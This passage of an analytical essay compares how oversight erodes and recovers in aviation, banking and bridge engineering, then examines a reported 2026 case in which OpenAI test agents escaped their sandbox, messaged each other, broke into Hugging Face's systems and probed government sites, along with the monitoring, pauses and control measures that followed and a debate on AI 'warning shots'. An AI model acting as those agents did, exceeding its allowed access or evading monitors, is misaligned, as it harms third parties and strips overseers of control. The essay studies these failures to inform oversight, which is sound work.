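The timing leaves room for a less favourable reading, because Boeing regained its powers as it was increasing production (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). But the FAA has not loosened all of its oversight at once. Its approval of the largest MAX model in October 2026 triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). In late November Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly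 line and speed up production (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). Whether this is another turn of the cycle will depend on what the FAA does in the next few quiet years, when production targets are higher and the blowout is further in the past.

### Bank rules after the financial crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks borrowed heavily and regulators let them. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. This included regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession.

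In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, was among those who had asked for a higher threshold, telling a Senate committee in 2015 that banks like his did not threaten the financial system. The Federal Reserve loosened its own rules for banks of this size in 2019.

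Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, and the bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Two other banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months.

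The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April, partly blamed the 2018 law and the looser supervision that followed. Supervisors had grown less assertive and took too long to act on problems they knew about. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The older liquidity rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could sell quickly, and in December 2022 it would have fallen about 9 per cent short of that requirement.

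It is less clear that the old rules would have saved the bank. The official stress tests of the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so they could well have missed the danger from rising rates. A 9 per cent shortfall is also small compared with the quarter of deposits that customers tried to withdraw in a day. The 2018 law probably made the failure more likely, mainly through its effect on supervisors, but the higher threshold alone does not explain the failure.

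Oversight recovered much less after 2023 than after 2008. The government protected all of the bank's depositors and lent to other banks on generous terms, which stopped the panic but kept the damage small enough for most voters to ignore. Within days, members of Congress introduced a bill to undo the 2018 change, but it did not pass. In July 2023 regulators proposed that banks with over $100 billion should hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. After banks campaigned against the proposal, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced in September 2024 that the increase for the largest banks would be about half as big, and even that version never took effect. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve said it would cut its supervision staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

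*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, by the legal scholar John Coffee (2012), explained this pattern before most of it had happened. Many people lose a little when financial rules are weak, but they are scattered and badly organised. The banks are few, rich and well organised, so they usually get their way. A crisis changes this for a while by giving ambitious politicians a reason to organise the public. Once the crisis has passed, the politicians move on and the banks regain their influence. Regulators write the detailed rules half-heartedly and enforce them weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts back the law itself. Coffee called this the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

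Unlike explanations based on staff turnover and fading memory, Coffee's account does not require anyone to forget. Banks remember the rules, and the public may remember the crisis but is no longer organised. This suggests that better records of past crises would do little, but a permanent, well-funded body that argued for depositors might slow the decline.

Coffee also thought that preventing one bank's failure from spreading to others has even fewer advocates than protecting ordinary investors. Pension funds and unions, which would usually oppose the banks, may side with them because tighter rules can reduce lending and employment. Something similar might apply to AI oversight, since many of an AI developer's customers benefit from faster releases and no particular group represents the people a rare, severe failure would harm.

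Coffee (2018), writing in the year Congress raised the threshold, observed that the retreat from Dodd-Frank had been much faster than the retreats after earlier crises. Coffee thought stress testing may have been the law's most useful part, and noted that it had predictably been rolled back. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse five years later fits the sine-curve theory fairly well. But the history does not support the equal rises and falls, or the steady pace, that a sine curve implies. The theory also does not specify how large a crisis must be to organise the public, so it can explain both the strong response of 2010 and the weak one of 2023 after the fact.

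Other legal scholars see a ratchet instead of a cycle. They argue that Congress passes badly designed laws in a panic, and that the American system makes these laws so hard to repeal that rules pile up after each crisis. Dodd-Frank supports both accounts. Most of the law remained in force after 2018, as the ratchet account predicts, but supervision weakened, as Coffee predicts. The number of supervisors working on each bank would probably rise and fall over time, even as the pages of regulation grew steadily.

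### A bridge collapse every thirty years

The best-known claim that disasters recur at regular intervals comes from bridge engineering. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that five major collapses had been evenly spaced. Discover magazine lists the collapses.

| Bridge | Year of collapse | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 |
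| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 |
| West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 |

Their explanation resembles the other accounts of erosion. Engineers use a new type of bridge cautiously at first. As it succeeds, they build it longer and slimmer, with a smaller calculated safety margin, until they meet a kind of failure that had not mattered in smaller bridges. The profession then becomes careful again or adopts another type of bridge. Thirty years is also roughly an engineer's career, so the people who remember the early worries would have retired. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006) describes medieval cathedral builders who went higher with each success until the cathedral at Beauvais collapsed in the thirteenth century.

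The collapses look too regularly spaced to be due to chance. If major collapses happened at random, once every 31 years on average, about four in ten of the gaps between them would be shorter than 10 years or longer than 60. All four gaps here are between 28 and 33 years.

But Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents, not just the five collapses, according to Sean Brady in *The 30 year failure cycle*. If those accidents had been spread evenly over the same 123 years, there would have been more than one a year, and almost any sequence of dates would have had an accident close to each date. The regularity therefore depends on which accidents count as major. The Quebec Bridge collapsed again in 1916 while workers were lifting its new middle section into place, and the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio fell in 1967, killing 46 people. Neither is among the five. There may be good reasons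 for leaving them out, since Sibly was mainly interested in failures caused by stretching an existing design too far.

Erosion would not be expected to produce such regular gaps anyway, because when a weakened system fails depends on chance. That is why the teeth of the simple sawtooth model were so uneven. If bridges did fail almost exactly every thirty years, something other than erosion would have to explain the regularity.

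The engineer and historian Henry Petroski extended the pattern and expected another major failure around 2000. In *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004), he treated footbridges as the latest case. The most famous, London's Millennium Bridge, closed two days after opening in 2000 because it swayed when people walked on it, but it did not collapse. When a motorway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, killing 13 people, Petroski told Discover that 2007 might still be in range. If a failure seven years late counts as a success, one seven years early presumably does too. That fourteen-year window covers about half of every thirty-year cycle, so the prediction would have had a good chance of success even if collapses were random.

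### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Challenger, the 737 MAX and Silicon Valley Bank became case studies because something went wrong. Investigators found that people had relaxed safeguards beforehand, but people relax safeguards in most organisations. Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster, including permanent rush, weak internal controls and a reluctance to hear bad news, are widespread in the information technology industry. If these conditions are common and disasters are rare, finding them after a disaster is weak evidence that they caused it.

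This can be misleading. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organisations relax a safeguard over ten years and 100 keep it, and that an organisation that keeps it has a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident.

| | Accidents if relaxing makes no difference | Accidents if relaxing doubles the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 900 organisations that relaxed | 45 | 90 |
| 100 organisations that did not | 5 | 5 |
| Share of accidents that followed a relaxation | 90% | 95% |

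An investigator who studied only the accidents would find a relaxed safeguard behind almost all of them in both cases, and could hardly tell a harmless relaxation from a very dangerous one. Comparing accident rates, 5 per cent against 10, would show the difference, but that requires also studying organisations that had no accidents. The drug-company study by Haunschild and colleagues was better designed in this respect, because it included 98 companies that had no serious error.

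Banking gives a rough idea of the missing cases, in which rules were relaxed and no failure followed. The 2018 law loosened requirements for many banks with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets, and most of them did not fail in 2023. They may have been well run, or lucky that their depositors didn't panic. Nobody writes a long report on a bank that survives, so these cases are much harder to learn about than the three failures.

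Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the records. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to avoid this by reconstructing how the foam losses had looked to NASA's engineers at the time. The engineers were dealing with many other faults, and flights that lost foam were often followed by flights that didn't. NASA did respond to some of the other faults, and three times after Challenger it grounded the Shuttles for a month or more to deal with technical problems, including damaged wiring and cracked parts that could have destroyed a Shuttle. These decisions would probably be famous if NASA had chosen to keep flying and lost a Shuttle. They were expensive and delayed the space station, so they count against the idea that NASA had simply stopped caring about safety.

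Reforms that lasted are just as easy to overlook, because no relapse draws attention to them. Two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme that independently checks that submarines meet safety requirements. It was still working 40 years later, when the Columbia investigators held it up as a model for NASA, partly because budget pressure hardly affected it. American deposit insurance dates from the bank failures of the early 1930s, and Congress has since increased the amount it covers.

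A fairer test of the cycle would start with reforms instead of disasters. Researchers could list every safeguard an industry introduced after accidents in, say, the 1980s, and record whether each was still in force after 5, 10 and 20 years, who weakened it and whether accidents followed. NASA's reforms alone would give a mixed result. The redesigned joint survived until the Shuttle retired, control from headquarters lasted about ten years, and NASA never created the independent safety office that the inquiry asked for.

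## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and what followed

No AI reform is old enough to follow for twenty years. The first large case in AI began in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has published dates for much of what happened before and afterwards, so we can compare the sequence of events with those in accidents in older industries.

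### Warnings before July

The first signs came in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), when the company was training several research models it did not plan to release. Late that month, a team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents and saw agents reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

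Security staff opened an incident the next day. They closed a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the next day its investigators connected the intrusion to its models. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, eight weeks after the first signs.

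The repair in early July dealt with the service that had failed but did not change the agents' behaviour. The people in charge of the repair did not know that agents had found a way to message each other, although another team had seen signs of it in May. To them, the trouble probably looked like a fault in one piece of software, so carrying on after the fix would have seemed reasonable. Barkett and colleagues found similar failures of communication in older disasters.

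OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitoring, software that reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flags anything suspicious. It covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. The tests also lacked the protections that customers' versions of the models have, because OpenAI wanted to learn what the models could do. The 898 tasks were very hard and included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93 per cent came from this unsolved group. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they tried.

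OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer in the same test. The monitoring estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI had improved its monitors by studying the records of this incident, and the ones it had in early July might have caught less. But some agents wrote openly that they were attacking another company, which even a cruder monitor would have had a good chance of noticing.

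*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed its part in the intrusion, describes a model for very long tasks that some staff had been using. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not predicted, so the company withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI therefore learned from small failures in this model but missed them in another, probably because different teams were watching the two models.

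### The August pause

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company also stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company soon opened a narrower, more secure way to run code, and then decided which kinds of work could safely resume.

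On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. According to a statement reproduced by US Rep. Lieu's office, early results were strong enough that OpenAI could not "rule out Critical capability level at this time". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company informed the administration voluntarily.

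OpenAI announced the rest of its response on 18 August. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the pause covered only certain models and one kind of training. Even so, according to Fortune (2026), it was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

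The company also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as its existing GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors check all text the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

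This monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as OpenAI uses to run the monitored models, but a smaller share of its total computing. Suppose a training run uses 1,000 chips to run a model and another 1,000 to update it from the results. Monitoring would add about 200 chips, or 10 per cent of the whole. That is still a large recurring expense, as greasing a tail screw was, and OpenAI bears it every day whether or not the monitors find anything.

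### The second pause

On 20 September an agent on a training task got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot service. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, gives the company's account of the timing. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, staff began their review 3 minutes later, and they ended the run after two and a half hours.

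OpenAI announced a second pause, covering training, testing and tool use by its newest models. It had also just disclosed that some of its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found publicly available information on a financial regulator's site and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

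OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

OpenAI's alert came after 15 minutes in September, whereas in July it came more than a week after the first intrusion into Hugging Face. But stopping the September run took five times the half-hour that staff had for the most serious alerts. This alert may have ranked lower, since OpenAI considered the event less severe.

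During the pause, on 28 September, the company published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. These guidelines call for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. They describe full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, lists some of the main requirements:

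- Somebody from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety argument, and the training team has to reply.
- Each senior leader who reviews the argument, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alert in time.
- The leader in charge of a run answers for its safety in performance reviews.

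The last of these addresses the mismatch in timing that Marais described. A manager whose yearly review covers incidents has a more immediate reason to care about them. But everyone who holds a veto works for the company and may share its wish to release models quickly. In September the company was still putting the guidelines into practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that models are trained without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. In research work, a command to stop a model takes effect within 35 seconds. In August, staff still made the decision to stop and had half an hour to do so.

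The tightening in September and November followed a failure that did little harm. Tightening after small failures can keep oversight steady, but people often don't do it after near misses. OpenAI had particular reason to take this one seriously because it came two months after a much worse failure, while the press and politicians were still paying attention.

### Other developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meta also reported that a model had escaped its test environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).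 Most of the actions, which included attempts to create fake identities online, involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the rise in reported incidents from the summer of 2026 probably came from companies looking harder rather than from agents getting worse, since companies searched old records for behaviour they had not looked for before. A record can look worse as checks strengthen, just as it can look better as they weaken, and either way we need to adjust for the amount of checking. Without knowing how much activity each company reviewed before and after July, we cannot tell how fast the true number of incidents was rising.

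The disclosures suggest that one developer's accident can make others look for the same problem, much as Madsen found among coal mines. But searching old records is easier than slowing down, and a disclosure does not prove that a developer has strengthened its checks.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, but that the company had objected to the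 way Korbak did it. METR, which evaluates AI models, had investigated the July incident with another outside organisation, Redwood Research.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company can have good reasons to control who shares details of its security weaknesses, but it can also use such rules to get rid of critics. The effect on oversight depends partly on what the remaining staff believe. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's explanation of the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement. If so, it could weaken the guidelines the company had published eleven days earlier, which rely on employees to write frank dissent reports. Fear of punishment had a similar effect on American pilots' reports of near-collisions.

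Outside criticism continued on 22 October, when METR and Redwood published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year, as Reuters reported. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified this.

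### Eroded or never extended?

OpenAI's published account does not describe people relaxing a check little by little, as happened in the Alaska Airlines case. Before July, the company concentrated its monitoring on advanced training runs and internal use of its models, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor everything that involved tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the model behind the incident ran without monitoring because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

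On this evidence, OpenAI had never extended its oversight to these tests. The safety margin still shrank, because the models became more capable while the checks stayed much the same. A test environment with few safeguards does little harm as long as the models inside it cannot get out.

Coverage can also shrink without anyone switching off a monitor. Suppose a developer has 90 monitored runs and 10 unmonitored ones, and a year later it has 180 and 40. The monitored share has fallen from 90 per cent to about 82, and the number of unmonitored runs has quadrupled. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether this happened.

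Parts of the story do resemble erosion. The company had run earlier models through such tests without a disaster, which may have made the weaker safeguards seem adequate. Staff also resumed testing a few days after agents caused an outage. Because of the weakness METR and Redwood found, even the official coverage may have overstated what the monitors could see. Still, the case is much stronger evidence that a visible failure restores oversight than that small relaxations wear it away.

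If oversight had eroded, the obvious remedy would be to make existing checks harder to relax. When checks fail to keep up, a developer also has to reconsider what they cover each time its models improve. OpenAI's framework did not fully do this. The version reproduced in *Preparedness Framework* restricted the release of models at the High level of danger, but required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The model that drove the July incident was never meant for release, so unless OpenAI had classed it as Critical, neither rule would have required protections during testing.

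### The incident or Astra?

According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined how urgent they were. The Astra finding gave OpenAI a separate reason to act. Its framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which Fortune describes as a commitment to pause. Astra played no part in the incident, so OpenAI would probably have slowed Astra's development even without the incident.

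The measures themselves give some idea of which cause mattered more for each.

| Measure | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Halt to advanced models that could run code or reach the internet | The incident, since it came before the Astra finding |
| Monitoring of tool-using training and tests for models at Sol's level or above | The incident, since the model involved was about as large as Sol |
| Training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible | The incident |
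| Monitoring of everything Astra does with tools | The Astra finding |
| Strictest isolation for work on Astra and on cybersecurity | Both |
| Two-week training pause and hold on the largest run | Both, in unknown proportions |
| Automatic stops during training | The July and September events |

Without the incident, OpenAI would probably have tightened its rules for Astra and left most work on less capable models unchanged. If the incident had happened without the Astra finding, OpenAI would probably have fixed the test environment and extended its monitoring, perhaps with a shorter pause or none. The two causes may also have influenced each other. OpenAI made the Astra decision 17 days after disclosing its part in the intrusion, based on preliminary tests that could not rule out danger, and people are likely to be more careful with a model when they have just underestimated another.

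OpenAI's own description is weak evidence either way, because presenting the pause as the planned result of a policy makes the company look more in control than a hurried reaction would. In its later report on the incident, OpenAI described the safeguards as a response to both developments and called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI already had a policy and a highly capable model coming up, so the accident probably sped up and widened changes that were already partly under way. Kingdon's theory predicts this, because a crisis has more effect when a solution is already available.

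### The PocketOS database

A smaller failure had narrower effects. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used one of Anthropic's Claude models. It deleted the database with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access key that allowed far more than the task needed. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the loss publicly, and it received wide attention for a company of that size.

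Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that deletions of this kind no longer take effect immediately. This modest repair protects all of Railway's customers and needs almost no upkeep. In that respect it resembles the redesigned joint on the Space Shuttle, which outlasted NASA's organisational reforms. A rule requiring a person to approve every deletion would have been much easier to relax later. The repair does not stop an agent with a key that grants too much access from doing other damage, such as overwriting records or sending them to strangers. Each user has to prevent that separately by giving agents narrower access.

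### Signs of a relapse

By early December, less than five months after the incident, almost every change OpenAI had announced to its safeguards tightened them. We would expect this at this stage whether or not a relapse follows. NASA started cutting the Shuttle's costs nearly three years after flights resumed, and the extra safety in coal mines took about five years to disappear. The safeguards will face a harder test after a year or two without another incident.

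| Measure | Position in 2026 | Possible sign of a relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Models that require monitoring | Sol's level and above, when using tools | A higher threshold, or exemptions for routine tests |
| Share of test violations that monitors catch | Not published | A falling share, especially after a cut in monitoring costs |
| Time to stop a model | Within 35 seconds of the command, in research work | Longer times in practice drills, or more runs that continue during a review |
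| Internet access during training | None | A growing list of approved exceptions |
| Dissent reports and vetoes | In the September guidelines | Shorter reports, and objections that never delay a run |
| Organisations told about unauthorised activity | More than 100 | Fewer notices while staff also review less activity |

Some of these measures are easy to misread. Monitoring might cost less because engineers have made it more efficient or because it has become less thorough. To find out which, a developer could secretly plant 100 violations in its own records every quarter and count how many the monitors find. If they found 95 at first and 80 a year later, the share they miss would have quadrupled. An absence of vetoes could mean that the safety arguments are good or that nobody dares to object. The number of pauses is hardest to interpret, since more pauses could mean that the models are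 more dangerous or that the company is more careful.

The timing of any relaxation would also be informative. If OpenAI restored internet access after months of successful tests of the new isolation, it would be learning, but if it did so the week after a rival released a better model, it would more likely be drifting. In late November the company said its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed rules that would require all developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Such rules would reduce the disadvantage of keeping its safeguards. If rivals do not accept them, OpenAI will have to decide how long it is willing to bear that disadvantage alone.

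## Whether AI accidents will keep restoring oversight

OpenAI tightened its checks within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. People who work on AI safety have long disagreed about whether accidents will keep having this effect. They call a survivable AI failure a "warning shot" if it is serious enough that it might lead people to act against larger dangers. Oversight can keep recovering from erosion only if such failures do lead people to act.

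### Many failures, and weaker systems first

Optimists expect many failures, because developers constantly train and replace models and something can go wrong with each new one. Models' abilities are also uneven. One that writes excellent code may badly misjudge how closely staff are watching it, so if it attempts something dangerous, it could well fail in a way that people notice. Less capable systems come first, so the early failures should mostly be survivable. These failures also give engineers real cases to study, as crashes do for aviation investigators.

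In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that most people won't accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives. He finds this partly encouraging, because they do start paying attention then.

History offers some support. An article in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compares the international response to several disasters and alarming discoveries.

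| Event | International response |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews from 1982 |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Binding treaty in 1987, 13 years after scientists first raised the danger |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19 | Binding agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks, without the United States and with no direct means of enforcement |

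Fukushima and Chernobyl both received the highest rating on the international accident scale, so severity alone does not explain the difference. According to the article, countries agree more readily when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, their interests line up, a remedy exists and a trusted institution can bring them together. After Chernobyl, workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff could draft treaties. The ozone treaty came after the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the gases the treaty would restrict. These conditions come from the same few cases that illustrate them, so those cases can't test them.

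AI currently meets few of the conditions. No international body combines technical expertise on AI with the standing to convene rival governments, and experts could argue for months over whether a model, its operator or an attacker caused a failure. Some preparation has begun. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents. The rules would escalate a Russian-linked effort to plant propaganda in AI training data, after which ten major chatbots repeated its claims about a third of the time.

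The Chernobyl conventions also did less for safety margins than their quick adoption suggests. They oblige countries to warn each other about nuclear accidents and make it easier to send help. A treaty on the safety of power stations followed only in 1994. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led American power companies to set up an institute that inspected their plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the institute. A modest accident can therefore matter a good deal if it leads to an institution that people can build on after a worse accident.

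### Why a warning might fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of AI much more capable than humans. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that any AI clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster will be much weaker than the AI they fear, so people may draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could say that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Behaviour that would once have been alarming also becomes familiar, so an AI that tries slightly harder to escape than the last one did will not be news.

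They compare this with COVID-19. Some biologists had warned for years that laboratories studying dangerous viruses were not careful enough. Whether or not a laboratory caused it, the pandemic was an obvious occasion to restrict the riskiest research, but as of August 2025 that research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world. The subject had become politically divisive, which may have made restrictions harder to pass than before.

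*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, by the essayist who writes as Gwern, makes the more general objection that people have to infer that an event was a warning shot, because they can't observe it directly. By definition, nothing terrible happened, so one person may see a warning where another sees a trivial bug. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users. It could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny, made memes about them and got used to them. Gwern notes that people can read the near misses of the Cold War as proof that nuclear war was close or that the safeguards held. Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments found much the same ambiguity, though with smaller stakes.

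A shock can also make people speed up. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 to show that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts. Americans had known about Soviet science without worrying much, but by 1959 the budget of the US National Science Foundation was three times what it had been before the launch. The launch hurt nobody, and the purpose of the response was to win a race. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably expect many governments to respond to a frightening AI in the same way.

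Neither side thinks an accident is enough by itself to restore oversight. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them had prepared beforehand.

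### How many chances

Some people who favour an immediate halt to the most advanced AI development have listed conditions for an accident to restore oversight. The accident must come early enough for people to act, and it must be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a workable remedy must be ready.

Suppose an accident has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of these seven conditions, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, so most accidents fail as warnings. But after ten such accidents, the chance that at least one has met all seven is about 90 per cent. Someone who expects many accidents can therefore be optimistic that one will serve as a warning, while agreeing that any particular one will probably change little.

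Most of the disagreement is about whether the ten chances are independent. If one accident fails as a warning because the public is divided over AI, the next will probably fail for the same reason. Each accident also makes the next less surprising. The sceptics' best evidence would be a series of worsening incidents that drew weaker and weaker responses.

Different kinds of disaster also fail to meet different conditions for restoring oversight. Experts still dispute the origin of COVID-19, so they might never establish that AI had helped to create a new virus. A cyberattack on a power grid or a water company would be easier to trace, but people might respond by buying more AI for defence. How vivid an attack seems to the public depends little on the attackers' technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security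 profession remember it. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline company never reached the equipment that controlled the pipeline, but it led to queues for petrol, panic buying and White House involvement.

### Reading the events of 2026

By these standards the Hugging Face incident was a mixed warning. It was clearly the work of AI agents, and OpenAI itself traced and disclosed the cause. But no service the public relies on stopped working, so it was vivid mainly to people in the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally".

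The hopeful reading relies largely on how AI insiders responded. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Alexander thought the letter brought the idea of a slowdown into mainstream politics, and he reported that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic about the outcome. Soares thought it was too little, too late.

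Others drew nearly opposite lessons from the incident. Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from how little damage it did, which he compares to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The comparison is fair if AI continues to become more capable. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argued that the real lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, the AI researchers Gebru and Bender blamed poor security and said that talk of a "rogue model" lets a company shift responsibility onto its product.

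Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, stressed that leading closed models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards mistook the request for hacking, while a freely downloadable Chinese model had helped. Hugging Face's business benefits when such models are popular. The Chinese model only examined the records afterwards and did not identify the attacker. In August, Delangue wanted companies to be required to report attacks by AI agents publicly, but did not support a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. By September he thought existing computer-crime laws were probably enough (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*).

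So even the victim did not want the strongest new controls. Klonick, Gebru and Bender do not excuse OpenAI, but their diagnosis supports better security and corporate accountability, while the letter's supports slower development. Supporters of these two remedies could compete for the same political opening. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, warned his own side against claiming that the incident proves that training in good behaviour fails. OpenAI may not have given the models involved any such training, so campaigners who make that claim may look foolish later.

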